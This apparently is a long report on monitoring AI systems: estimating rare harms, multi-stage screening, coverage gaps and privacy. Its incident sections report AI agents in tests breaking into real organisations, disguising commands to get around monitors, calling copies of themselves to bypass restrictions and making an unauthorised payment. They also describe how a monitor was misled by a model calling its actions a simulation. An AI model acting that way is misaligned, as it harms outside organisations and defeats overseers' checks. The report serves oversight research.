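Measuring such small probabilities can take a very large number of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one, much as monitors correct for oversampling refund conversations. With 500 replies, the method can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only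 a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. However, even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is a poor guide to the rate of harm when thousands of people word the request differently.

### Searching for likely examples

Developers also need examples of the behaviour, preferably ones that the model might really produce, because a probability does not show what the behaviour looks like. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested methods for generating such examples. They collected a billion replies from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and labelled them for simple features such as a swear word or a mention of goblins. This gave them real examples of behaviours with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, which they could compare with the artificial ones.

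No method produced realistic examples of rare behavior with little compute. When someone asks what "get sandbagged" means, the model swears in about one reply in 18,000. In one genuine example, it swears in passing while giving an otherwise ordinary definition. A version given instructions that encouraged swearing insulted the user instead, and a version with altered internal activity wrote gibberish. Training the model on genuine examples gave much more natural results but took 3.7 million runs of the model, mostly to find those examples.

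*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) searches for whole conversations that elicit misbehaviour. One language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the replies, then revises its approach based on what worked. The software also steers the tested model towards words it is likely to produce both normally and when instructed to misbehave. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, this produced higher scores than the same system without the additions. Ordinary sampling needed between 11 and 898 attempts to match the score of one steered reply.

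The search also changed which models looked safe. Under the simpler system, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The stronger search found the two equally unsafe. All four models in the study were small, but the result is a good reason to distrust a weak search when it finds no harms.

None of these methods can show how often real users encounter a behaviour. Xun and colleagues mostly use fixed prompts, and Skapars and Manino use invented customers. Skapars and Manino say their scores measure how readily a behaviour can be elicited, which may differ from how often it occurs. The same limit applies to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, in which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour on artificially generated prompts.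 Their figures allow a fair comparison between models, but the team does not present them as rates in actual use. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search may find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and may also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

A search might reveal that the assistant gives out a customer's address to anyone who claims to be their spouse. Only the companies' records can show whether anyone has tried this, but the developer can fix the fault without knowing. It can also use the invented conversations to build an automated check for the archive, similar to Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts.

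### Whether a rare harm matters

Some harms are too rare to justify this effort. If the assistant swears at one customer in ten million, the company can apologise when that customer complains. Mohl and colleagues likewise think that extremely low flaw rates are probably acceptable in a benchmark. But the importance of a harm also depends on how many times people use the system and how bad each case is:

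expected loss = rate × uses × harm per case

Angell and colleagues give the example of a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million. With a million queries a day, it will happen once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one case on any given day. Even a single case can be serious. Xun and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

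Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds a day, worth $30 each, for a daily loss of $30,000. It also reveals an address once in ten million conversations, or once every ten days. If some of those addresses reach violent former partners, the average harm might be equivalent to $1 million per case. The expected loss is then $100,000 a day, more than three times the loss from refunds. The $1 million is a judgement, but the expected loss from revealed addresses would exceed the loss from refunds at any figure above $300,000.

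Severity also determines how large a clean sample has to be. By the rule of three, n clean records put an upper bound of 3/n × uses × harm per case on the expected loss. To show that a $30 mistake costs less than $30,000 a day, the developer needs about 3,000 clean records. To show the same for a harm of $1 million per case, it needs about 100 million, which is all of the assistant's conversations for 100 days.

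## Screening every record: how it works and what it costs

Universal screening usually has three stages, and software does most of the reading. A cheap filter checks every record and flags a small share. A stronger, more expensive model examines the flagged records, and people read the ones it passes on.

The filter can be a very simple rule or a small model. A rule for finding replies in which the customer-service assistant gives away another customer's card number might flag every reply that contains a long string of digits. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI uses classifiers that look for signs of malicious activity in a model's internal processing and tool use, and send anything unusual to a second, more advanced set of classifiers.

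A crude first filter saves money. Clio, an Anthropic system that uses a model to summarise conversations, cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. At that price, a filter could screen 100 million conversations for $49,000. A model 50 times as expensive would cost $2.45 million to run on all of them, but only about $2,500 to run on 100,000 that the filter had flagged.

### From 100 million records to a thousand

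Suppose 100 of the 100 million conversations reveal a card number. A filter with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 95 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flagged record in 1,050 would be a true case, even though the filter classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly. This happens because harmless conversations outnumber true cases by a million to one, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true detections. Reading all the flagged records would take about 5,000 hours.

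A second stage makes the reading manageable. Suppose the stronger model catches 90% of the true cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records:

| Stage | Records in | True cases passed on | False alarms passed on | Hours to read what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100 million | 95 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Stronger model | 100,095 | 85.5 | 1,000 | 54 |

About one record in 13 is now a true case, but the developer misses 14 or 15 of the 100 cases instead of five. If the human readers also recognise only 90% of the cases that reach them, the whole process finds 77.

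A developer that publishes only the first figure, 95%, therefore gives too favourable an impression of its monitoring. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI wants companies to publish this second figure, along with the share of each type of traffic that they monitor.

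### When two checks make the same mistake

The figure of 1,000 false alarms holds only if the stronger model is no more likely to wrongly flag the filter's false alarms than other harmless records. This is often untrue, since both can mistake a sixteen-digit order number for a card number. If the model wrongly flags 20% of the filter's false alarms instead of 1%, people have to read 20,000 of them, which takes 1,000 hours. To estimate this workload accurately, the developer can measure the model's false alarm rate on records the filter has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

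Under the same assumption, the two stages together catch 95% × 90% = 85.5% of true cases. They can catch slightly more, up to 90%, if the model tends to miss the same cases as the filter, because it then misses fewer of the cases the filter passes on. They can never catch more than the weaker stage would alone, because both stages must flag a case. This is a good reason to make the first filter lenient and accept more false alarms.

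Shared weaknesses are much more harmful when a developer runs two monitors and investigates anything that either one flags. If each monitor catches 95% of cases and their errors are independent, together they miss only one case in 400. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss one in 20, and the second monitor adds cost without catching anything more.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

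Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not screen most of its own model tests this way. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to search 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the intrusions. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network to find secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration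 had left the connection open.

In four runs, one model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

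Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to save time in the July search, and the search missed a batch of transcripts from other tests with internet access. The company found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth intrusion, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of an outside organisation's machine and read someone's personal information. A more sensitive check would not have found this case in July, because the transcript was not among the records searched.

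Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52. A filter this lenient makes sense here because an intrusion over the internet will nearly always leave an address in the record. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

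A random 1% sample of the transcripts would very probably have missed all four incidents. Counting each incident as one record, the chance of including at least one would have been 1−0.99^4, or about 4%. (Counting all seven runs involved raises this to about 7%.) A 95% chance would have required a random 53% of the archive. The targeted search in July was far more efficient, finding three of the four incidents with 0.03% as many transcripts as the later search.

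The wider search is fairly reassuring, but it does not prove that there was no fifth incident. A search that catches a share s of true cases has a probability of s^4 of finding all four known ones again. That probability is still 5% when s is only 47%, so a search that misses half of all cases could still find all four. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than an unknown one, because the investigators already knew what they looked like.

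All four incidents happened in tests, and the wider search covered tests and training runs, not customers' use of Claude. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products and were instructed to attack something. Four incidents in 481 million is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude attacks outsiders when customers use it. The case is still useful for monitoring released systems because the arithmetic of searching an archive is the same.

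### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Anthropic found three of the intrusions, the earliest from April, only in late July, and the fourth, from January, only in August. A check that runs before each action could have prevented them. In August, Anthropic built such a check, a classifier, for its high-risk tests. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

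A blocking check must work quickly and can use only what has happened so far, whereas a later reviewer can take hours and read the whole transcript. False alarms from a blocking check are also more disruptive, because they interrupt a customer or stop an agent halfway through its work, while a false alarm in an archive takes up three minutes of a reader's time. Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when agents take many actions. If a check wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block.

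Anthropic tested two blocking checks from its products, and a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, to see which would have caught the first three incidents. One blocking check, the cyber classifiers, stops customers from using Claude for hacking. The other, the auto-mode classifier, stops Anthropic's coding agent from taking dangerous actions its user did not intend.

| Check | Booby-trapped package (Mythos 5) | Company with the same name (Opus 4.7) | Scan of 9,000 targets (internal model) |
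|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (blocking) | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier (blocking) | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Later review | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

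The cyber classifiers did best because a single flagged turn can end a session. But Anthropic does not use either blocking check in its cybersecurity tests, because both would flag too much of the work the tests are supposed to measure. Deciding whether to use these checks is easier for a company that sells an assistant for refunds, because its customers have no legitimate reason to break into anything.

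The later review failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. For the internal model, the monitor flagged actions only when it had the reasoning. On these results, running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, would have caught all three incidents. Two monitors that both read the reasoning might easily have made the same mistake about Mythos 5.

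Blocking also does not replace a search of the archive. If the developer of the customer-service assistant discovers that the assistant has been revealing card numbers, a new block can protect future customers, but the company can find out whose numbers were already revealed only by searching old records.

### OpenAI's monitor and its 50-petabyte review

OpenAI was already screening some of its own agents before the break-in at Hugging Face. In March 2026 it said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work that coding agents do for its staff. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's reasoning, and sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It caught agents disguising commands to get around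 monitors, calling copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees noticed independently, and offered this as evidence that it worked. GovAI finds this unconvincing because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. A model that checks copies of itself may also share their blind spots or even cover for them. OpenAI's researchers have said that they run several monitors, including older models, over each record partly for this reason.

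The 99.9% coverage figure was for coding work, but the agents that later caused trouble were in training and testing. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of that traffic only after the incidents. A human decision also contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity in a test. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier. Anthropic has had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers mistook some of its monitors' warnings about flawed tasks for false alarms.

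After the break-in, OpenAI began using AI models to search its old records. By early August it had searched more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of processor time. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost at $4 million to $15 million, most likely around $7 million. At $7 million, the cost would be about a tenth of a cent per log.

The review then grew, and Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that it covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses about 7,000 processors, at a cost that OpenAI puts at over half a million dollars a day. That is more than $15 million a month. OpenAI works backwards through the records month by month. It runs a broad search followed by three rounds of AI review, and human investigators then examine each remaining case.

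By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had, or may have, bypassed their security controls or disrupted their services. A notice does not mean that an agent reached private information. One month into this larger review, OpenAI had found no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases.

Many of these discoveries came late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 published incidents. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI found out in September. Another agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told officials on 10 September (ABC News,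 *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Officials in New South Wales did not hear until 1 October that an agent had apparently extracted unpublished fire statistics in June. Part of each delay came after OpenAI discovered the incident, so faster screening would have removed only some of it.

These agents were also being trained and tested, not used by customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the models in that incident lacked the safeguards of its released products, and that the main model was an internal prototype.

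Screening as the work happens also requires extra computing, about 20% for OpenAI's safety monitoring during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Agents are expensive to monitor because they produce so much text. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, while a conversation about a refund might take a few minutes. At Clio's price, screening the assistant's million daily conversations would cost about $490 a day, far less than the expected loss of $100,000 a day from revealed addresses. The cost of computing is therefore rarely a good argument against screening every short conversation.

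### Sampling what the screen did not flag

Companies often combine screening with sampling at the first stage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's account of its safeguards, lists the share of each type of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors cover. One monitor reads all the output of common types of agent when they use extended reasoning. Another reads 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers. Concentrating on the riskiest traffic is sensible, but the 0.02% rate provides almost no protection against rare harms. If 100 records in the miscellaneous traffic showed a harm, the monitor would have only a 2% chance of reading at least one of them.

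Sampling is just as necessary when a screen covers every record. Reviewers can count the false alarms by reading the flagged records, but they can estimate how many cases the screen missed only by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. Customer complaints and staff reports will reveal some of the missed cases, but not a representative selection.

For a common problem, this takes little work. Suppose a screen for mishandled conversations flags 6,000 of the assistant's million conversations in a day, and people confirm that 5,000 of them are real mistakes. People then read a random 2,000 of the 994,000 unflagged conversations, which takes 100 hours, and find ten more mistakes. Each sampled conversation represents 497 unflagged ones, so the screen missed about 4,970 mistakes. Its sensitivity is therefore about 50%, and the true number of mistakes is nearly twice the 5,000 it caught.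 Because the sample contains only ten missed mistakes, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 35% to 68%, but even at 68% the screen would need improvement.

For rare harms, the same method is much weaker. The filter for card numbers left about 99.9 million conversations unflagged, five of which were true cases. If people read a random 10,000 of these and find nothing, the rule of three puts the rate of missed cases below 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 30,000 missed cases. Lowering that limit to 100 would mean reading about three million conversations, which would take 150,000 hours. Anthropic's search has the same problem, because its first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. Finding nothing in a random 10,000 of them would still allow about 140,000 missed incidents. Confidence in that search has to come mainly from the argument that an intrusion leaves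 an address behind.

The stronger model can do some of this work. Running it on a random million of the unflagged conversations would cost about $25,000 at the price assumed earlier, and people would then spend about 500 hours reading some 10,000 false alarms. If they found no true case and the model's sensitivity was 90%, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases would be 3 / (0.9 × 1 million), or about 330 cases in the whole archive.

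However, the 90% has to hold for the cases that the filter missed. It may hold for a card number written out in words, which a search for digits would miss but a language model would probably recognise. It will not hold if both checks fail for the same reason, for example if two monitors both believe an agent's claim to be in a simulation. People therefore need to read some of the random sample themselves, including records that both checks cleared.

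## Records that monitors do not receive, and privacy

Premise 2, that every record had a chance of entering the sample, matters as much to universal screening as to sampling. But monitors rarely receive every record, sometimes because of a mistake and sometimes because a company has promised its customers not to keep any records.

### How a small gap can hide most cases

Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of all records that the monitors can draw or screen. If an effect has a rate of r₁ among those records and r₂ among the rest, the true rate is

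c·r₁ + (1−c)·r₂

Suppose monitors receive 99% of records, and the harm occurs once per million in those records but 1,000 times per million in the missing 1%. The true rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 per million, and 10 of those 11 cases are in the missing records. Even a perfect check of every record the monitors receive would therefore miss about 91% of cases. A sample of the same records would put the rate at one per million, about one-eleventh of the true rate.

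The share of cases that the monitors cannot see depends on the coverage and on how much more common the harm is in the gap:

| Coverage | Equally common in the gap | 10 times as common | 100 times as common | 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

When a company reports 99% coverage, readers may assume that the missing 1% of records resembles the rest. That is reasonable if the records went missing by chance, for instance because a server lost some of its logs. It is much less safe if people can choose to keep their records from the monitor, since anyone planning to misuse the system has a reason to do so.

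Monitors usually do not know r₂, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true rate could lie anywhere from c·r₁ to c·r₁ + (1−c). For a common effect, this range is narrow relative to the rate. If 30% of the covered conversations are about writing and coverage is 99%, the share for all conversations is between 29.7% and 30.7%. But if a harm appears once per million covered records, the true rate at the same coverage could be anywhere from about one in a million to 1%. Reading more of the covered records does not narrow that range.

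A small sample from inside the gap helps far more. Suppose five of the 500 companies using the customer-service assistant do not share their logs, which removes 10,000 conversations a day. If they let someone spend 150 hours reading a random 3,000 of these, and none reveals an address, then by the rule of three, r₂ is below 1 in 1,000. The gap can then add at most about 10 cases per million conversations overall, instead of 10,000.

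Monitors also need a reliable figure for c, and they will overstate it if they divide by the traffic they already know about. A safer total comes from a separate system, such as customers' bills. If the company billed for 100 million replies last month and the monitors received 97 million, three million are missing. The figure also depends on the type of traffic. OpenAI's earlier figure of 99.9% was for coding traffic. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitors could draw on only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running GPT-5.5 or anything at least as capable, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

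### Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the replies, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

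A setting meant only for internal use caused this by turning off blocking and logging. If someone had asked for dangerous help, no reviewer would have received an alert. The monitoring team could not tell whether the lack of alerts meant there was no misuse.

There was some reason to fear that misuse was more common in this gap than elsewhere. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic says many of those vendors did so poorly. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

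Anthropic could investigate because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during those 11 months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

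This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single serious case. Its strength depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 recognised. Someone could also disguise a genuine attempt as a red-teaming exercise. Even if a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contained no bad ones, there could still be about 35 bad ones in the full set, at 95% confidence.

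The gap was still open when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, and that report did not consider the human-feedback platforms. Anthropic now assesses the risk in February as "low" rather than "very low". It also thinks it is now more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it hasn't found. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern, and points to how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

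Companies need sources of information that do not depend on their own list of records. More screening would not have revealed this gap, just as a better check would not have found the batch of test transcripts that Anthropic's July search missed. In April 2026 an outside tip told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

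### Zero data retention and customers' own machines

Other gaps in the records are deliberate. A hospital, bank or law firm may not be able to let a supplier keep its confidential documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore offered approved business customers "zero data retention", which means the provider stores neither the request nor the answer after responding. The terms vary by product and include some exceptions.

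The provider can still run a classifier while processing a request, block a dangerous answer, and store the classifier's verdict without the text. But nobody at the provider can later read flagged conversations to find false alarms, or unflagged ones to find what the classifier missed. The provider also has no old records to search if it discovers a new kind of fault, so Anthropic could not have investigated its human-feedback gap under these terms.

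The records may still exist, because a bank that forbids its supplier to keep conversations often keeps them itself. The developer of the customer-service assistant could ask each of the five companies in the gap to draw 600 random conversations, have its own staff read them, and report only how many revealed an address. That would give the developer its sample of 3,000 without any conversation leaving the company that owns it. However, a company has a reason to report a low number, and its staff may interpret the definition differently. Mixing in artificial conversations with known answers would show whether the staff apply the definition correctly, but only an independent auditor would do much to stop a company from hiding cases.

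When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no conversations and may not know who is using the model, so it cannot calculate c, let alone r₂. The developer can measure rates in the service it hosts, but it has no basis for presenting them as rates for all use of the model.

### The case against keeping and reading everything

A regulator could close many of these gaps by requiring companies to keep and screen every conversation. The main objection is privacy.

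A company that can check every conversation for leaked card numbers can also use the same system for surveillance, such as finding political opinions or plans to form a union. Often this only requires changing a few sentences in the screening model's instructions. Such searches were too expensive when people had to read the conversations. At Clio's price, searching 100 million conversations costs about $49,000, so law and company policy now have to provide the protection that cost once did. A government that can compel a company to run such a search gains the same power.

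Archives can also leak. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The possible damage grows with the amount stored. At a million conversations a day, the assistant's archive would hold 30 million after a month and about 1.1 billion after three years.

Companies can also use the records they collect for safety for other purposes, and users have little control over this. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic's privacy policy lets it train models on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training. This exception has a sensible purpose if Anthropic uses the conversations to improve its classifiers. But when a harm is rare, most flagged conversations are false alarms, so such an exception may mostly affect people who did nothing wrong.

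Monitoring may deter people from seeking help. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people. If a tenth of them stopped confiding in the chatbot because they knew someone might be watching, that would be 120,000 people. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor, but others might tell nobody.

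Deterrence would also make the monitoring less accurate. When people move to a private tool, monitors no longer receive their records, and the people with the most to hide are likely to move first. Coverage and r₁ then fall, while r₂ rises. The company could report that a harm has become rarer when it has only moved outside the covered records.

### Machine-only checks, totals and early deletion

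Companies reply that software does nearly all of the reading. This protects users because staff cannot gossip about conversations they never see. But flagged conversations still go to people, and a check for suicidal intent will flag some of the most private ones. Software can also harm a user even when no person reads the conversation, for example by wrongly closing an account.

If a company promises that nobody will read unflagged conversations, it gives up the best way to count the cases its check misses. It could ask users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

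Aggregation offers stronger protection, because analysts see only totals or descriptions of groups, as they do with Clio. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an "automated, privacy-protecting pipeline" to study OpenAI's agent Codex. They compared personal accounts, organisations' accounts and OpenAI's staff, and found that more than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's earlier studies of ChatGPT had left out business accounts, so aggregation may let researchers study some traffic that people would not be allowed to read.

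It can also give outsiders some access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. In the pilot, Claude reads a sample of conversations, and the system groups or tallies its answers, with a minimum size for each group.

The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides rare harms. If a system leaves out groups of fewer than 100 conversations, an analysis of a million conversations cannot reveal anything rarer than 1 in 10,000. Lowering the minimum weakens the protection. For example, if an employer sees that the number of staff asking about pregnancy rose from zero to one in the week a new colleague arrived, the employer can guess who asked.

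If a company deletes everything after 30 days, a thief, a government or a new manager can find only the last month of conversations. However, companies often discover faults much later. In late July 2026 Anthropic found an intrusion from April, and its review of the human-feedback platforms went back to May 2025. Deletion after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in both cases. A court can also order a company to stop deleting records, so the company cannot guarantee that it will delete them on schedule.

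### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed copyright by training models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to show how often it copied their work, but OpenAI was deleting chats at users' request, normally within 30 days.

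The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that consumers deleted, but not those of ChatGPT Enterprise or of customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

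The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations the publishers needed. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million. OpenAI had the stronger argument for estimating an overall rate, because a sample six times as large narrows the margin of error only by a factor of about 2.4. The publishers had a better case if they wanted to compare rates from month to month.

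After the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI objected to handing over all of it. It proposed to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. But whoever chooses the search terms also decides which conversations the other side will find. Conversations without copied text are also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

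OpenAI said in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the sample and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). If each instance was in a different conversation, the rate is 1.2 per million conversations, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. A sample of 120 million conversations would have narrowed the interval to roughly 1.0 to 1.4, which would hardly have changed either side's argument.

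Even 1.2 copies per million conversations amounts to 1,200 per billion. The rate also has other limits that a larger sample would not remove. It counts only verbatim copying, not close paraphrases, and covers only the conversations that OpenAI still had. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that on 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. The publishers also accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. If people who copied articles deleted their chats more often than others, the true rate was higher than the rate in the sample.

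According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026. Their own motion covers only model training, so a ruling on it might not settle how much the copying in conversations matters.

Lawyers and experts in a dispute about newspapers have obtained 20 million conversations between ChatGPT and people who have no part in the case. Removing names and addresses makes it harder to identify someone, but a person who describes an unusual illness, a small town and a recent divorce may still be recognisable.

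### Sampling without keeping everything

Sampling only partly protects privacy if a company first has to keep every record. OpenAI drew a sample of 20 million conversations from the many billions it held, which spared most users from having the publishers' experts examine their chats. But the rest stayed in OpenAI's archive, where a breach, another court order or a change of policy could still expose them.

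A random sample does not require such an archive. When a conversation ends, software can save it with a probability of 1% and otherwise delete it. This would keep about 10,000 of the assistant's million daily conversations, nearly always within 300 of that figure. The company can save refund conversations with a higher probability and correct for this with weights, as in any stratified sample. Frequent users get less protection. If someone has 30 conversations a year, there is a 26% chance that the company keeps at least one.

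A small permanent sample would also have helped Sharma and colleagues, who had to study the trend in harmful conversations with Claude using only conversations that users had chosen to rate. A few thousand random conversations from each month would have been a much better basis for comparing common effects over time, although the rarest effects would still have required far more.

A company that keeps only a sample of conversations and deletes the rest usually cannot go back to a particular case. If 100 of 100 million conversations reveal a card number, a 1% sample will contain about one of them, and the company cannot use it to identify the other 99 customers. If a customer complains about a refused refund, the record will usually be gone. Screening each conversation before deleting it helps only with faults that the company already knows how to recognise.

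A company can combine the two approaches by keeping everything for 30 days, for screening and handling complaints, and then keeping only confirmed cases and a random 1%. With a three-year limit on the sample, the assistant's archive would hold about 41 million conversations plus the confirmed cases, instead of 1.1 billion. This seems to suit a service to which people bring their private troubles, even though some faults will be discovered too late to trace everyone affected. It would be a poor choice for the logs of agents in cybersecurity tests, because those logs contain far less about anyone's private life, a single case can be very serious, and Anthropic's earliest known intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months.

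## Software that is updated: how long evidence stays valid

Premise 3, that the system stays the same while the monitors gather evidence, rarely holds for long. The developer of the customer-service assistant updates it twice a month, the companies edit their own instructions, and engineers may change the serving software, which runs the model and passes requests to it.

### When the customers change instead

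A measured rate can move even if nobody changes the system. In the earlier example, the assistant mishandles 0.59% of conversations overall, but 8% of those about refunds, which make up 5% of the total. If the share of refund conversations doubles to 10% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 0.98%. The assistant is still as good at each kind of conversation as before, so going back to the previous version would not lower the rate.

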